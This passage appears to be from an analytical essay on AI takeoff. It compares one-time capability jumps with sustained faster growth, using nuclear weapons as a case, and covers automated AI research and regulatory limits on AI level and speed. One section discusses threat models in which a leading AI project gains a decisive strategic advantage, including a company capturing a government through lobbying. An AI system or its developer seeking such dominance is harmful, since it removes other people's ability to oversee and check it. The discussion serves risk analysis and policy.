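Much of this change does not require further acceleration. The group extended the recent trend in AI's "research taste," its ability to choose good experiments, in a straight line and projected a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, with central estimates of July or September depending on how the group treats uncertainty. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. If these forecasts are right, a growth rate that rises once and stays there could be enough to automate AI research within about a year or two.

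The group's full model includes feedback from AI to AI research. When the group keeps only the simulated histories in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the median arrival date is February 2027. Feedback accounts for only part of the difference from July or September, because these histories also tend to start with better AI, whose research taste in September 2026 matches that of a typical human researcher.

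The group then added a second condition, that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. This moved the model's forecast later, because it ruled out many of the most explosive simulated histories. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, but most of the simulated histories that reach 1.7 in November rise even more steeply.

A simplified calculation shows how much the projection depends on the May 2026 figure. Between May and November, the extra speed from AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7 times the rate of progress without AI, a factor of 3.5. If it grows by the same factor over the next six months, progress in May 2027 will be about 3.5 times as fast as without AI. If the extra speed in May 2026 had been 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would have grown 14-fold by November, and the same calculation would give almost 11 times the rate without AI. If it had been 0.5, the result would be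 only about twice that rate.

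## When a one-time jump matters more

A lasting rise in the growth rate overtakes any single jump if it has enough time and room to grow. The jump can still matter more if it decides an important outcome before then, such as whether a country loses a war or a company loses its market.

### Nuclear weapons

Explosives are the clearest example. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale, or two doublings. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a further 11 doublings that would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits a slightly slower trend and finds the jump equal to around 7,000 years of earlier progress.

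Faster progress in chemical explosives could not have replaced the jump, because chemical reactions release far less energy than nuclear ones. AI Impacts attributes the jump mainly to this difference, not to the chain reaction. Even if chemistry had allowed explosives to improve a hundred times as fast from 1900 on, doubling in strength every five years, they would not have matched the first atomic bombs until about 1956, eleven years after the war ended.

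Timing may also have contributed. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realized that one was feasible. The bomb therefore seems to have been worth its cost before that discovery.

The important change in 1945 was that one aircraft could now destroy a city. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed, but later improvements to the bomb came too late to affect the war.

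Yield, the total energy of an explosion, still grew enormously after 1945. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons of TNT and the Nagasaki bomb 21, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026). In 1961 the Soviet Union tested the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba. Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* puts its yield at 3,500 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which is nearly 12 doublings in 16 years. Part of the increase came from the Tsar Bomba's greater weight, about 27 tonnes. Its yield per kilogram was only about 400 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, a smaller gain than the 2,250-fold jump of 1945.

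The area a bomb destroys also grows more slowly than its yield. By a common approximation, it is proportional to the two-thirds power of yield, so 3,500 times the yield destroys about 230 times the area. Few targets are that large, so once a single bomb could destroy a city, making it thousands of times more powerful added much less. Modern warheads typically range from tens of kilotons to several megatons.

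For cost, later progress mattered more than the jump to nuclear weapons. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the Manhattan Project's full cost included, so AI Impacts finds no clear gain in cost-effectiveness from the jump. An American plan from 2013 works out at about $400 a ton, roughly 40 times cheaper than the $16,800 figure, although this estimate is very rough and some of the weapons may have been refurbished old ones.

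AI could cross a threshold in a similar way if an almost complete system is nearly useless. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this "missing gears" and gives the example of whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. An emulation with 99 percent of the work done would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the brain's abilities.

Uneven AI skills could also produce a jump. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving to replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts doubts that this effect is often large, because one kind of system frequently replaces another but large discontinuities are rare. Also, new technology can usually help people before it replaces them, as AI already does in programming.

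### A jump that starts faster growth

Suppose a single advance lets AI do research on its own. The advance is a one-time jump, but the research it makes possible raises the growth rate, so the question of which matters more has no clear answer.

Suppose the advance is worth two years of past progress, and progress then runs at three times the old rate. After five years, AI is 12 years ahead of its old trend, with two of those years coming directly from the jump and ten from the faster growth. The jump matters more than its direct contribution suggests, because without the advance growth would not have sped up and AI would still be on its old trend. If the company had made the advance but never used it for research, AI would still be two years ahead.

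In general, removing the jump costs

D + (k − 1)t

years of progress, while removing only the rate rise costs (k − 1)t. In the example, these add up to 22 years, nearly twice the actual lead. The two contributions overlap, so nobody can rank them as separate causes. Many of the historical trends that changed pace sharply also had a jump at the time, so this problem isn't peculiar to AI.

The jump might be small even if the rise in the growth rate is large. One argument for a big jump is that a company could immediately run thousands of copies of the first AI able to do research. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can run on millions of computers at once, but it usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already on them. So copying can make a jump bigger but is unlikely to cause one. AI already does a growing share of Anthropic's research,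 so a model that could do all of it would probably replace models that were already doing most of it.

A small increase in the share of tasks that AI can do could still start very fast growth if it removes the last human bottleneck. In Tadepalli's model of research, raising that share from 90 to 99 percent raises the maximum output about 350-fold.

### Leads between competitors

A developer that makes a jump worth a year of past progress is immediately a year ahead of its equals, whereas a public discovery that doubles everyone's growth rate doesn't help any developer gain on the others. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* argues that a discontinuity would very probably leave one project ahead at first, because one project would reach it first. By contrast, all projects could speed up together, even in an intelligence explosion.

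A rate rise that only some developers share opens a gap gradually. If one developer moves at k₁ times the old rate and its rivals at k₂ times, the gap after t years is

(k₁ − k₂)t

years of past progress. A developer at twice the old rate, with rivals at 1.5 times, needs two years to open the gap that a one-year jump opens at once.

Faster growth can also change the value of an existing lead. Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and the amount of work their AI can do doubles every year. The leader's AI can then do 1.41 times as much work as the follower's. If growth speeds up, the effect on this lead depends on the cause of the speedup.

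If each developer speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later, and the gap in ability widens. If public research speeds both up on the same day, the ratio of their abilities stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's current level sooner. The table shows both cases after each pace has lasted at least six months.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage if it stays six months ahead | Time lead if the advantage stays at 1.41 times |
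|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

A lead from a jump can shrink in the same way. If a developer jumps a year ahead of its rivals and all developers then move four times as fast, the rivals reach its current position in three months. The developer would have to use its advantage quickly.

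The most extreme advantage is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). AI Impacts thinks this arguably requires a large discontinuity. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it doesn't require one.

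Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that a great power with a 30-year lead could have taken over the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead is only about four months to three years, and technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage at more than 30 percent.

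The leading project could use all public research and keep its own results secret, so it would always have more research to draw on than any rival, even if it made fewer discoveries than everyone else combined. Spies might steal some of the secrets, but Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

In his illustrative scenario, the lead shrinks from a year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the pace, they are worth only 5 to 50 years. They would meet his own standard of 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. The historical comparison is also imperfect, since Germany in 1939 relied on trade and supply lines that did not exist in 1910.

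Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he describes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, while the distance between them grows. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

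Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying might speed up less than technology does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

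A project that keeps its discoveries secret also gives up income, while its competitors can sell theirs and buy more chips. This objection is weaker for AI companies, which already sell access to their models without revealing how they train them. Rivals could also form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI research depends heavily on talented people talking face to face, so it would be harder for rivals to organize sharing it than to organize a trade embargo.

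Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and other political means.

Kokotajlo's corrected argument depends on where the acceleration comes from. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff attribute their reported twelvefold uplift to internal models. Competitors cannot use those models, so this kind of acceleration favors whoever is ahead. But published research and employees who change jobs still help everyone, and OpenAI has stayed close enough to Anthropic that no decisive gap is visible yet.

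### How much warning each gives

Suppose a dangerous ability is four years away on the old trend. If AI jumps ahead by four years of progress at the old rate, the ability arrives the same day. If the growth rate doubles instead, it arrives in two years, and if the rate triples, it arrives in 16 months.

People also need time to recognize the change and respond. Let the ability be X years away, and suppose that confirming a faster trend takes c years and putting a response into effect takes another R. At k times the old rate, the response is ready in time only if

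k ≤ X / (c + R)

With X at 4, c at six months and R at 18 months, the limit is 2. Doubling the rate leaves just enough time to respond. If the rate triples, the warning comes ten months before the ability, but the response takes 18 months and so comes eight months too late.

A small jump can be less dangerous than a large jump or a gradual speed-up. If a dangerous ability is four years away and AI jumps ahead by one year, three years remain at the old rate, and the surprise may alert people. People might ignore a gradual speed-up for longer because it is easier to get used to. Jumps give the least warning when they carry AI past the threshold for the dangerous ability. Such jumps also deprive researchers of slightly weaker systems on which they could have tested safeguards.

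Anthropic's recent progress shows how long it can take to confirm an acceleration. METR's comparison puts the start of the faster period around October 2025, but METR did not publish its assessment until 13 months later. By then Anthropic, moving at about twice its old rate, had made as much progress as would previously have taken roughly two years. Earlier signs, including the first estimates after Mythos Preview in April, could not distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year, so a response that took 18 months would be too late.

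### Rules about level and rules about speed

A rule can restrict what AI is able to do or how fast it improves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses both in its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is a test of their level of capability. It will also consider the threshold met if progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

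Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a single lucky model should not be enough.

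Anthropic chose AI research partly because faster progress there could make every other threat in its policy develop quickly. In its November filing for a stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration test, and Cotra thinks it already has.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting AI's level of ability instead, calling on AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the proposal gives no number for it and names nobody to enforce it.

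Such limits could also restrict speed. Suppose each limit is a year of progress at the old rate beyond the last, and the company must stop at each one for a six-month safety review. It could then pass at most two limits a year, however fast its research, so its average pace could be at most twice the old rate. If the reviews took only a day, the limits would hardly slow it.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it measures. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed basing limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). But from GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models became much more capable while their ability to predict text, measured after the first stage of training, hardly changed. A limit on perplexity alone would have done little to restrain that improvement.

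In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the proposed SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company could release an advanced model. If the requirement covers only release, a company could still use an unapproved model internally to speed up its own research.

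A speed limit needs a clearly defined measurement period because the same lead looks like a much larger speed-up over two months than over a year, as with Mythos Preview. A limit on yearly growth might therefore allow a jump that is immediately dangerous. The SAFE AI Act's outline covers such cases separately, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

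Neither bill is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progressed at twice its old rate, it would advance as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years.
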